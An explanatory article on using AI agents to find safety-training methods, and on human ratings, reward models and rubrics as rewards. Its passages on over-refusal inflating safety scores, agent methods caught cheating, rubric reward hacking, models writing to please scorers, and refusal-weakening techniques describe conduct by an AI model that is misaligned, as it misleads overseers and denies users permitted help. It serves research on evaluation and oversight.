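Chen and colleagues tested whether the combined score mattered by giving one team a single prompt-injection benchmark. The team's best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. Of two others the team had not optimised for, the method closed 2.0% of the gap on one and widened the gap by 11.9% on the other.

The same method closed 69.4% of the gap on the hidden benchmark. If the researchers had checked only that benchmark, they would have concluded that the method generalised. A single hidden benchmark is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, so the main result depends more on the Petri audits.

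A larger experiment on jailbreaks had three teams of eight agents, and each team had a different benchmark. The teams trained and scored 453 methods. Each team made progress on its own benchmark, but its winning method's average score on three benchmarks the team hadn't seen stayed within 0.03 of the untrained model's.

Many of the methods raised the score by making the model refuse more often. On HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, methods that failed a check for excessive refusal closed 80.1% of the gap, while those that passed closed 28.6%. In the worst cases, the model complied with only 6% of harmless requests, below the minimum of 58% needed to pass.

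### Comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also recruited 28 people who had worked in technical AI safety for 2.5 years on average. Each had published on at least one of the ten failures. They contributed 30 ideas covering seven of the failures and had up to eight hours for each idea. The research team implemented the ideas and scored them the same way as the agents' methods.

After an average of 6.4 hours of searching, the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures. The agents closed 67% of the gap on jailbreaks, compared with 10% for the best human idea, and 26% on sycophancy, compared with 12%. No human idea for social bias or reward hacking scored above zero.

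The contest was uneven because the researchers had one attempt per idea and never saw a result, while the agents tried about 150 methods and kept the best. With that many attempts, luck alone can raise the winning score. If all 150 methods were equally good and measurement noise had a standard deviation of 5 points, the best score would be about 13 points above the true value. Noise of that size could explain nearly all of the agents' 14-point lead on sycophancy but not their 57-point lead on jailbreaks.

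Chen and colleagues treat the result as evidence for dividing the work so that people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, excluding training hardware, while the researchers earned $150 an hour.

Starting from a human idea didn't help the agents either. They reached similar scores in the 30 runs that began with one and the 30 in which they chose their own direction. All of them had first read the same survey of human research, so the experiment doesn't show that they could do without human ideas altogether.

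### What the capability gate let through

The gate used 300 questions from MMLU, which tests college-level knowledge, 200 arithmetic problems from GSM8K, and 200 prompts from IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions. For each benchmark, the evaluator calculated a 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true accuracies that fit the measured result. It rejected a method only if the trained model's interval lay entirely below the original model's on at least one benchmark.

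Eight of the ten reported methods kept or improved the model's MMLU score, and seven kept or improved its GSM8K score. The largest reported fall in arithmetic was 10 points, for the method against reward hacking. All ten methods lowered instruction-following. The methods against prompt injection, deception, jailbreaks, privacy violation and hallucination lowered it by 9.5 to 12 points, and all five passed the gate.

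They passed because the test was small. For an accuracy p measured on n prompts, the interval extends on each side by about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n).

If the original model follows 70% of 200 instructions correctly, its confidence interval runs from about 64% to 76%. If training lowers that to 58%, the new interval runs from about 51% to 65%. The two overlap slightly, so the method passes despite a 12-point drop. Chen and colleagues put the largest drop that can pass at roughly 11 to 13 points, and acknowledge that the gate "rules out a collapse rather than certifying that capability is unchanged".

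Two intervals can overlap even when the difference between their estimates is statistically significant. In this example, the standard error of the difference is about 4.8 points, so any fall of more than about 9 points would be significant in an ordinary test at the 5% level. Most of the five largest falls would probably have been significant.

The drop in instruction-following across all ten failures is also hard to explain by chance. If training had no effect on it and the results were independent, the probability that all ten scores would fall is 1 in 1,024. Some failures used the same model, so a lucky score for the original model would make several methods look worse at once. Allowing for this raises the probability to about 1 in 200. Each drop alone could be noise under the gate's rule, but the ten together are good evidence that training reduced instruction-following.

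The first version of the paper described the agents as "preserving general capability". The revised version says "largely preserving".

The agents did try to protect capability. In 63% of their methods, they included something to keep the model close to its original behaviour, such as a penalty for drifting from it. One agent recommended a technique in the shared survey as an easy way to "buy back capability margin". But choices tend to end up close to a hard limit, and this limit was loose enough that a substantial loss of capability could go unnoticed.

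### What a tighter gate would cost

Making the test more precise would take fairly little extra time. To reject any fall of more than 5 points under the same rule, each interval could extend no more than 2.5 points on each side. At an accuracy of 70%, that takes about 1,300 prompts instead of 200. The existing check takes minutes, while training takes half an hour per method.

Comparing the models prompt by prompt would be even more efficient, because both answer the same 200 prompts. Suppose training makes the model fail 30 prompts that it used to pass and pass 6 that it used to fail. The pass rate falls by 12 points, with a margin of error of about 6 points, compared with 9 when the test ignores which prompts changed.

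The larger drawback is the loss of safety gains. A gate that caught 9-point falls would have rejected at least six of the ten reported methods: the five with the largest falls in instruction-following and the one targeting reward hacking. The agents would then have had to settle for other methods or find better ones. Chen and colleagues did not repeat the main experiment with a tighter capability gate, but they ran two other searches in which a strict gate on refusals had a large effect.

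In those searches, twelve agents spent a week on one larger model, trying to reduce ten kinds of harmful behaviour at once. Petri audits supplied the scores. Some behaviours were already rare, so a plain geometric mean would often have been zero merely because one of them had no room to improve. The researchers used

score = (number of behaviours improved ÷ 10) × (geometric mean of the gap closed on those).

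Closing 80% of the gap on one behaviour and none on the others scores only 8%, while closing 20% on all ten scores 20%.

They also added four checks to rule out methods that only made the model look safer. A method failed if the model produced gibberish, showed more signs of recognising that it was in a test, became significantly worse on any of the ten behaviours, or refused harmless requests more often than before.

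| | GLM-4-32B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Methods scored | 340 | 227 |
| Methods rejected | 73 | 90 |
| Rejections involving too many refusals | 69 | 84 |
| Best score among methods that passed | 21.6 | 38.7 |
| Best score among rejected methods | 48.0 | 54.4 |

On the smaller model, the best rejected method scored more than twice as high as the best permitted one and did better on nine of the ten behaviours. On self-harm, for example, it closed 58% of the gap, against 13% for the permitted method. The rejected method's average over-refusal rating was 1.87 on a scale from 1 to 10, which is what a model would get if it flatly refused a harmless request in about one conversation in ten and behaved perfectly in the rest. Whether the safety gains justify that much over-refusal depends on who is using the model, but the gate fixed the answer in advance.

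The refusal limit lowered the best score by less on the larger model. The four highest-scoring methods on that model also failed the arithmetic check, and the best method rejected only for over-refusal scored 42.8, not far above the 38.7 of the best method that passed. In both searches, the winning method was almost exactly at the refusal limit. Chen and colleagues point out that the searches ended after a week, so a method with a higher score and no extra refusals may still exist.

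The ten behaviours conflicted with one another less than they conflicted with helpfulness. About a third of the methods tried on the smaller model, and well over half of those tried on the larger one, improved all ten. Across both models, two methods failed the requirement not to make any of the behaviours significantly worse.

### The test on a Claude model

The main experiment used a strong AI to train much weaker ones. Companies may want to do the opposite and use a current model to align its more capable successor. Chen and colleagues tried this with Claude Sonnet 5 and an early checkpoint (a saved, partly trained version) of Claude Opus 4.8. The two models score 156 and 158 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one measure, so the successor was only slightly more capable.

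Sonnet 5 had to reduce all ten failures at once, and Petri scored its attempts. Sonnet 5 could create training data but not change the training method. The researchers rejected any attempt that made one of the failures significantly worse, made the model more aware of being tested, or increased refusals of harmless requests. Chen and colleagues report that they also rejected attempts with an invalid audit.

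Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 datasets in about 60 hours. The best one closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training. Sonnet 5's best dataset contained about 2,400 examples, built from simple templates and public data. For comparison, the training of Tülu 3, an open model, used roughly 300,000 pairs of answers ranked by preference.

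The two percentages are less comparable than they look. Sonnet 5 selected its dataset using the same kind of audit that produced the final score, and the 65% is the best of more than 50 attempts. Anthropic's full training presumably had many aims that this audit doesn't measure. The checkpoint had also already received some alignment training, so the result isn't due to the 2,400 examples alone. Chen and colleagues warn that the result covers only the ten failures and doesn't directly apply to overall alignment.

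### What the score and the gate did not cover

The agents chose only the methods. People decided that deception and sycophancy mattered, selected the benchmarks and checked about 25 examples from each by hand. A monitor caught cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods in the main experiment, and the researchers excluded them. The study therefore supports giving agents a well-defined safety problem, but gives little indication of what they would do if they could also choose the problem.

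The gate covered only arithmetic, college-level knowledge and instruction-following, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the methods may have harmed unmeasured capabilities. Such harm could be larger than the loss in instruction-following, because no check would have stopped it. A model might have become worse at translation or long conversations and still passed.

The agents' search had no score or gate for dual-use hazard. Some of the agents' methods find a pattern of activity inside the model that corresponds to a behaviour, such as refusing, and then strengthen or weaken it. Someone who wanted a model without safeguards could use the same technique to weaken refusal. That risk may be acceptable for techniques that researchers have already published, but the search could not take it into account.

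The approach also depends on people knowing about a failure and having a test for it. Chen and colleagues say that agents would have nothing to optimise against when a failure is new or too rare to have a benchmark. Other failures may appear only when an AI works on its own for several days, which would make each test of a method long and expensive. Safety could improve more slowly than capability for that reason alone.

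One of their suggested remedies is a model that predicts whether a safety method will work before anyone runs the experiment, like the honesty forecaster described earlier. If its training data recorded only the gap closed on safety benchmarks, it would learn to recommend the refusal-heavy methods that failed the gates. Also recording whether each method passed the gates would help, but a forecaster trained on the main experiment's results would learn that a method can pass despite a 12-point fall in instruction-following.

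## Can human judgments supply the missing values?

People can form an opinion about whether a study is dangerous or worth doing, even when no benchmark measures either. A developer can turn those opinions into a human-assigned value term, a part of the reward set by people's ratings or by a model trained to predict them. People can rate every proposal, write a rubric (a list of criteria that a language model checks one by one), or rate a sample of proposals that the developer uses to train a reward model to rate the rest.

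Having people rate every proposal keeps the reward closest to their judgment, but it takes too long to use in training. The generator that Tong and colleagues trained wrote eight ideas for each of 4,000 starting papers. At ten minutes per idea, reading them all once would take about 5,300 hours, or more than two and a half years of full-time work. Rubrics and reward models avoid this work, but they reproduce any flaws in the human judgments they are based on.

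### How often do safety researchers agree?

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) built a benchmark that tests whether AI models can predict which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers prefer. They first had to find out how well researchers agree with one another.

The study started from 93 proposals written by full-time researchers for Anthropic's fellowship programme. Claude Opus 4.6 worked out questions that might have prompted these proposals, then wrote new proposals to answer them. After several rounds of filtering, 45 questions remained, with three proposals each. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety rated the proposals, with four researchers rating those for each question. They scored each proposal from 1 (typical of a language model) to 5 (the level of an experienced full-time researcher) and said whether their confidence was weak,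 medium or strong. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two people in the other discussion pair. Guessing would give 50% agreement.

| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
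| All judgments | 53% | 49% |

The headline increase in agreement, from 53% to 68%, compares all the judgments before discussion with only the strongly held ones after it. Discussion didn't raise agreement across all judgments. The strongly held judgments make up about a fifth of the total, few enough that the 68% has a margin of error of roughly 12 points.

Low agreement doesn't mean that each researcher was guessing. Suppose one proposal in every pair really is better, and each rater picks it with probability a, independently of the others. Two raters then agree with probability

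a² + (1 − a)².

Agreement of 53% corresponds to each rater being right about 62% of the time, and agreement of 68% corresponds to 80%. A majority vote of five raters who are each right 62% of the time would be right about 72% of the time, so a developer could get better labels by paying more people.

Adding raters helps only when a disagreement has a right answer. Baig and colleagues recorded the researchers' discussions and used a language model to sort the causes of disagreement. In 23% of cases, the researchers had different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalise. In 17%, one of them had misread the proposal. In 21%, they gave different weight to importance, tractability and novelty, or combined them differently. More raters would correct the misreadings, but they can't settle how much importance should count against tractability, because that is a question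 of values.

To get a reliable benchmark from these judgments, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs where one researcher felt strongly confident after discussion and scored the two proposals at least two points apart. They also used no proposal in more than ten pairs. This left 92 pairs, and they estimate that other researchers agree with the recorded preference on 77% of them. The estimate combines scores from different people because the two proposals in many pairs answered different questions, so no other researcher had necessarily rated both. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had rated both, agreement was 83%.

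The filtering removed close calls, which a laboratory also has to decide. It also left the benchmark dependent on a few people's opinions. One researcher supplied 38 of the 92 preferences, three researchers including that one supplied 79, and four supplied none.

#### How well AI models did

The best AI model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, matched the recorded preference 60% of the time. Every other model was within statistical noise of guessing. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies that it got only about a quarter right on the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question. Baig and colleagues told both the researchers and the models not to focus on how well a proposal answered its question, but the models' written justifications often relied on that. When the team hid the question, the models' accuracy on those 18 pairs rose by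 17 percentage points.

Readers who discussed the benchmark online questioned the comparison with people. One calculated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal (six reading and four in discussion). The same reader thought the models were also too limited, since they used few words of reasoning and couldn't search the web. The 77% therefore estimates how well researchers agree after a quick read, and a funding panel with a day for the task might agree more.

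Another reader pointed out that the researchers, unlike the models, could discuss and revise their judgments. One of the benchmark's creators accepted that it might be fairer to conclude that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have talked. But he argued that a capable model should make better use of extra thinking time than of a scripted discussion. Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% with more reasoning, but it was the only model that improved in both formats tested.

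A third objection was that a benchmark for judging safety proposals also measures research judgment in general. A company that chose its training methods by this score might speed up all AI research, not just safety work. The creator replied that nobody knows how far such skills transfer, and that models would probably be much stronger already if the skills transferred easily. He also conceded that capabilities researchers could use the same method to collect reliable ratings.

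The rating form partly supports the objection. Researchers gave each proposal a single overall score, so they were partly rewarding a clear question and a sensible plan, which matter in any field. A reward based on these scores would therefore capture safety value only as one part of overall quality. The form also had no separate question about dual-use hazard.

### Whose ratings should count?

Gu and colleagues trained each of their reward models for TIGER on one rater's opinions. They then tested every model on every rater's preferences. The raters were the two PhD researchers and three language models, all of whom rated the same 2,000 ideas. The table gives the percentage of pairs that each reward model put in the same order as the rater, with guessing at about 50%.

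| Source of the reward model's training ratings | Predicting PhD researcher 1 | Predicting PhD researcher 2 |
|---|---|---|
| PhD researcher 1 | 76.6 | 74.6 |
| PhD researcher 2 | 74.7 | 80.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 67.1 | 62.0 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 60.5 | 53.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 54.4 | 45.8 |

Each PhD researcher's reward model predicted the other researcher's preferences almost as well as its own researcher's, but transfer between the language models and the people was poor. Some of that gap may exist because the reward models trained on AI ratings were also given a literature review and the others weren't. Even so, a developer who replaced the PhD researchers with Haiku to save money would have had a reward that predicted one researcher's preferences no better than chance.

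Two researchers are too few to show that people generally share the same taste. A reward model that copies one person's taste will also copy any bad intentions that person has, and Gu and colleagues warn that someone with harmful aims could use their method to generate ideas that serve those aims.

A developer who uses several raters has to decide how to combine their scores. Suppose a biosecurity expert gives an idea −2 because it could help an attacker, and a chemist gives it +2 for its elegance. The average is 0, the same as for an idea that both are indifferent to. Using the lowest rating preserves the expert's warning, but it gives every rater a veto, and unusual ideas rarely survive. Giving the biosecurity expert sole authority over hazard and the chemist sole authority over chemistry avoids both problems, as long as people agree on who the experts are. It's harder to name an expert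 on societal benefit. The raters in both studies were researchers, and the people whom a new medicine or a surveillance tool would affect had no say in the scores.

### What training does to a reward model

A reward model can predict ratings well on ordinary proposals and still mislead a system that is trying to score highly. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) is the classic study of this problem. Human ratings were too expensive to collect in the necessary numbers, so researchers at OpenAI used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on 100,000 pairs of answers that the gold model had labelled. They then optimised a language model's answers against a small reward model and used the gold model to check whether the answers had improved.

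When they picked the best of n answers, the true score followed the curve

true score = d × (α − βd), where d² = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

Here d measures how far the selected answers have moved from the language model's ordinary ones, α is the initial rate of improvement, and β is the rate at which it wears off. With invented values of 1 for α and 0.25 for β, picking the best of 10 answers gives a true score of 0.83, and the best of about 150 gives the maximum, 1.0. The best of 10,000 gives 0.81, and the best of 60,000, the most the researchers tried, gives 0.66. The small reward model's score keeps rising throughout. Reinforcement learning followed a similar curve, with ln d in place of the second d.

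Larger reward models and more labels raised the peak. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* reports that reward models of any size learned almost nothing from fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. That threshold comes from 2022 models. Gu and colleagues got the accuracies in the table by training a much newer model on ratings of 1,600 ideas.

The newer system was still easy to exploit. Gu and colleagues trained one version of their idea generator on predicted taste, with format and length penalties but no separate check on quality. GPT-5.6 Terra, the rater whose taste it had learned, preferred ideas from the full system, which also rewarded quality, in 69 of 76 comparisons. Two PhD researchers then made blind comparisons between GPT-4.1 and generators trained on their own ratings, with both taste and quality in the reward. One preferred the tailored generator in 19 of 30 cases and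 the other in 17 of 30. Chance alone would produce results at least that good about 10% and 29% of the time, so the evidence that people prefer the tailored ideas is weak.

### Rubrics for research plans

Rubrics are easier to inspect than a reward model because anyone can read the criteria. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) used rubrics to train a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model to write research plans. A language model read published papers and extracted from each a research goal and ten criteria for a good plan. During training, a frozen copy of the original Qwen model graded the plans using the criteria, which the model being trained could not see.

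For each criterion, the grader also checked the relevant part of the plan against seven general guidelines, one of which is "No ethical issues". It counted the criterion as met only if that part of the plan broke none of them. The reward was

criteria met ÷ total criteria,

minus 1 if the plan exceeded 750 words or had the wrong format.

Ethics therefore has an explicit but small place in the reward. If an ethical problem affects the part of the plan relevant to one criterion out of ten, the reward falls by 0.1, the same as for a vague description of the data. The plan can make up the loss by meeting another criterion. A plan that made AI systems safer would get no credit for that unless the criteria for its research goal included safety. Goel and colleagues leave judgments of scientific value to the people who set the research goals.

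Twenty-five machine-learning experts compared research plans that a model wrote before and after training. They preferred the trained model's plans in 70% of comparisons overall, but only 36% of the time on feasibility. The evaluation form covered soundness, clarity and likely results, among other things, but had no question on ethics or public benefit.

Over-optimisation appeared here too. After about 120 training steps, the grader's scores kept rising but those of a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4, stopped keeping pace. The later plans contained more superfluous detail, which may have inflated the grader's scores. The grader also rated the plans as increasingly cost-efficient, while the stronger judge rated them as less so. Goel and colleagues used the model from step 100. They point out that a developer training the most capable model available would have no stronger judge and would need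 human experts for this check.

#### Gaps in the grader and gaps in the rubric

A model can exploit a grader that applies the rubric badly, or a rubric that leaves something out. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured these problems separately. They trained a Qwen model to answer medical and scientific questions, using either a weak grader (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of three leading AI models then checked the grades.

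Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues took the criteria that the grader had newly marked as met and measured the share that all three judges rejected. With the weak grader, this share rose during training from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 28%. Both graders made the same kinds of mistake. They accepted answers that met only half of a two-part requirement, gave credit for claims the answer never stated, or treated an answer on the right topic as though it made the required point.

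Using a better grader didn't fix the problems with the rubric. On medical questions, the three judges preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when they didn't. On seven-point scales, training had raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual accuracy by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

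The likely reason is that the criteria mostly rewarded answers for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Such criteria carried about 90% of the rubrics' weight, and only 8.6% went to being correct or leaving out something undesirable. It is much easier to list what an answer should contain than all the ways it can go wrong. The evidence is a correlation, and AI judges supplied all the preferences, so people might have disagreed with them. But the imbalance would probably be worse in a rubric for dual-use hazard, because nobody can list every way a study might help an attacker. "Discusses possible misuse" is easy to write and to check, and a model can satisfy it with a standard paragraph.

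### How proposals come to please the scorer

A model can learn to write for its scorer without intending to deceive. If a paragraph on safeguards happens to raise a proposal's score, training makes such paragraphs more common whether or not the experiment has changed. According to Gu and colleagues, a model may learn to produce polished descriptions, repackaged literature and claims about experiments that nobody has run.

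As a defence, they had another model rewrite each idea in neutral language before the reward model scored it. Terra preferred the ideas from the system with rewriting in 45 of 76 comparisons, a small advantage. Rewriting can remove promotional wording, but it can't detect a plausible safety plan that no one will carry out.

Models can also learn the tastes of individual raters. When Baig and colleagues showed models examples of earlier preferences, the models often relied on simple cues, such as which techniques a particular researcher liked. A generator trained on that researcher's ratings could learn to mention those techniques in every proposal.

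Another difficulty is that human reviewers have learned to look for human mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an AI agent that names a test for hidden goals "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model taking it. A human researcher would be unlikely to do that, so a reviewer might not think to check for it, and training for approval would then not correct the mistake.

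Researchers have proposed several ways to slow the process. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) hides some of the criteria at each training step so that the model can't rely on any single one. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in the rubric before training begins. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest a warning signal that needs no outside judge. They compare the probability the model assigns to a rubric-guided answer with and without the rubric in view. The gap narrows while the model is really learning to meet the rubric's criteria, and with a weak grader it stopped narrowing at about the time the panel's scores peaked. Because the signal relies on the rubric, it can't reveal that the rubric is missing a value.

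### Review before the money arrives

People can also review a proposal's risks without scoring it, as Stanford University has done since 2020 through its Ethics and Society Review. Michael Bernstein, who co-founded the review, traces the idea to a colleague's remark that existing review boards consider risks to study participants but not to society (Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences, *New ethics and society review addresses ethical and societal impacts*).

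Researchers who apply to participating grant programmes write a statement of the risks their project poses to society and to groups within it, and commit to ways of reducing them. A panel of academics from different fields comments on the statement, and the two sides revise it together. The money isn't released until they finish. Bernstein told Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) that applications for internal funding were the "one point of leverage" in a field with no tradition of ethical review.

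*Ethics and Society Review* evaluates the first year, in which the panel worked with a large AI grant programme. Surveys and interviews indicated that researchers received the process well and that it influenced the design of their projects. The process also produced lists of common risks and ways to reduce them. The organisers evaluated their own process, and the results describe researchers' opinions and plans, so they don't establish whether the finished projects did less harm. The organisers recommended similar reflection to the US National Science Foundation, based on five years of experience, according to Stanford HAI (2024).

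Applicants have no score to maximise, because the process requires them to complete a conversation. That would change if a developer turned the panel's list of common risks into a rubric and trained a model on it. The model would learn to write statements for the panel that discuss each listed risk fluently.

The European Union's Horizon 2020 programme reviewed the ethics of proposals after ranking them on their science. *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020* explains that applicants filled in a checklist of ethical issues, and reviewers then scored the science. Excellence was the only criterion for European Research Council grants. The ethics review covered only proposals that had ranked high enough to be considered for funding, and at least two outside experts carried out the full screening. Such a review can stop or change a dangerous project, but it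 can't bring back a valuable one that the ranking has already rejected.

Dawson, Lignou and colleagues (2019), in *Why research ethics should add retrospective review*, argue that approval before a study begins has become a "tick box" exercise for some researchers, and that people should also review studies afterwards. For a model trained on human ratings, these later reviews would also show which raters had foreseen the harms and benefits, and a developer could give those raters' judgments more weight in the next reward.
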